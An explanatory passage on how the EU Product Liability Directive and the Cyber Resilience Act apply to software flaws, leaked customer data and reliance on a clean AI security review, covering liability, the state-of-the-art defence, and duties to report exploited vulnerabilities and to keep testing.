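The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of negligence, and weak cybersecurity can count as a defect. They can't exclude this liability by contract.

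The directive wouldn't help much with leaked invoices. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. A breach of privacy or a purely financial loss isn't enough by itself. A customer whose personal data leaked would more likely claim against the invoicing company under the EU's data protection law. The owner would usually depend on the contract and national law to recover anything from the AI reviewer. The European Commission dropped its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

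A clean report isn't a general defence under the directive either. In most cases a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time, but a clean report shows only that the manufacturer's own reviewer didn't find it. That defence should become harder to use as AI reviews improve, because a flaw that a $22 scan could have found was discoverable.

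The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. It generally excludes services that run only on a website, but an invoicing app for phones could be covered. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they may sell only products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", and must test them regularly and fix the flaws they find.

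The word "known" makes this rule possible for manufacturers to follow, since nobody could certify that a product has no unknown flaws. By itself, it would also reward companies for not looking, so the duty to keep testing matters. An owner who got a clean report in December and never scanned again would be breaking the rules despite knowing of no vulnerabilities.
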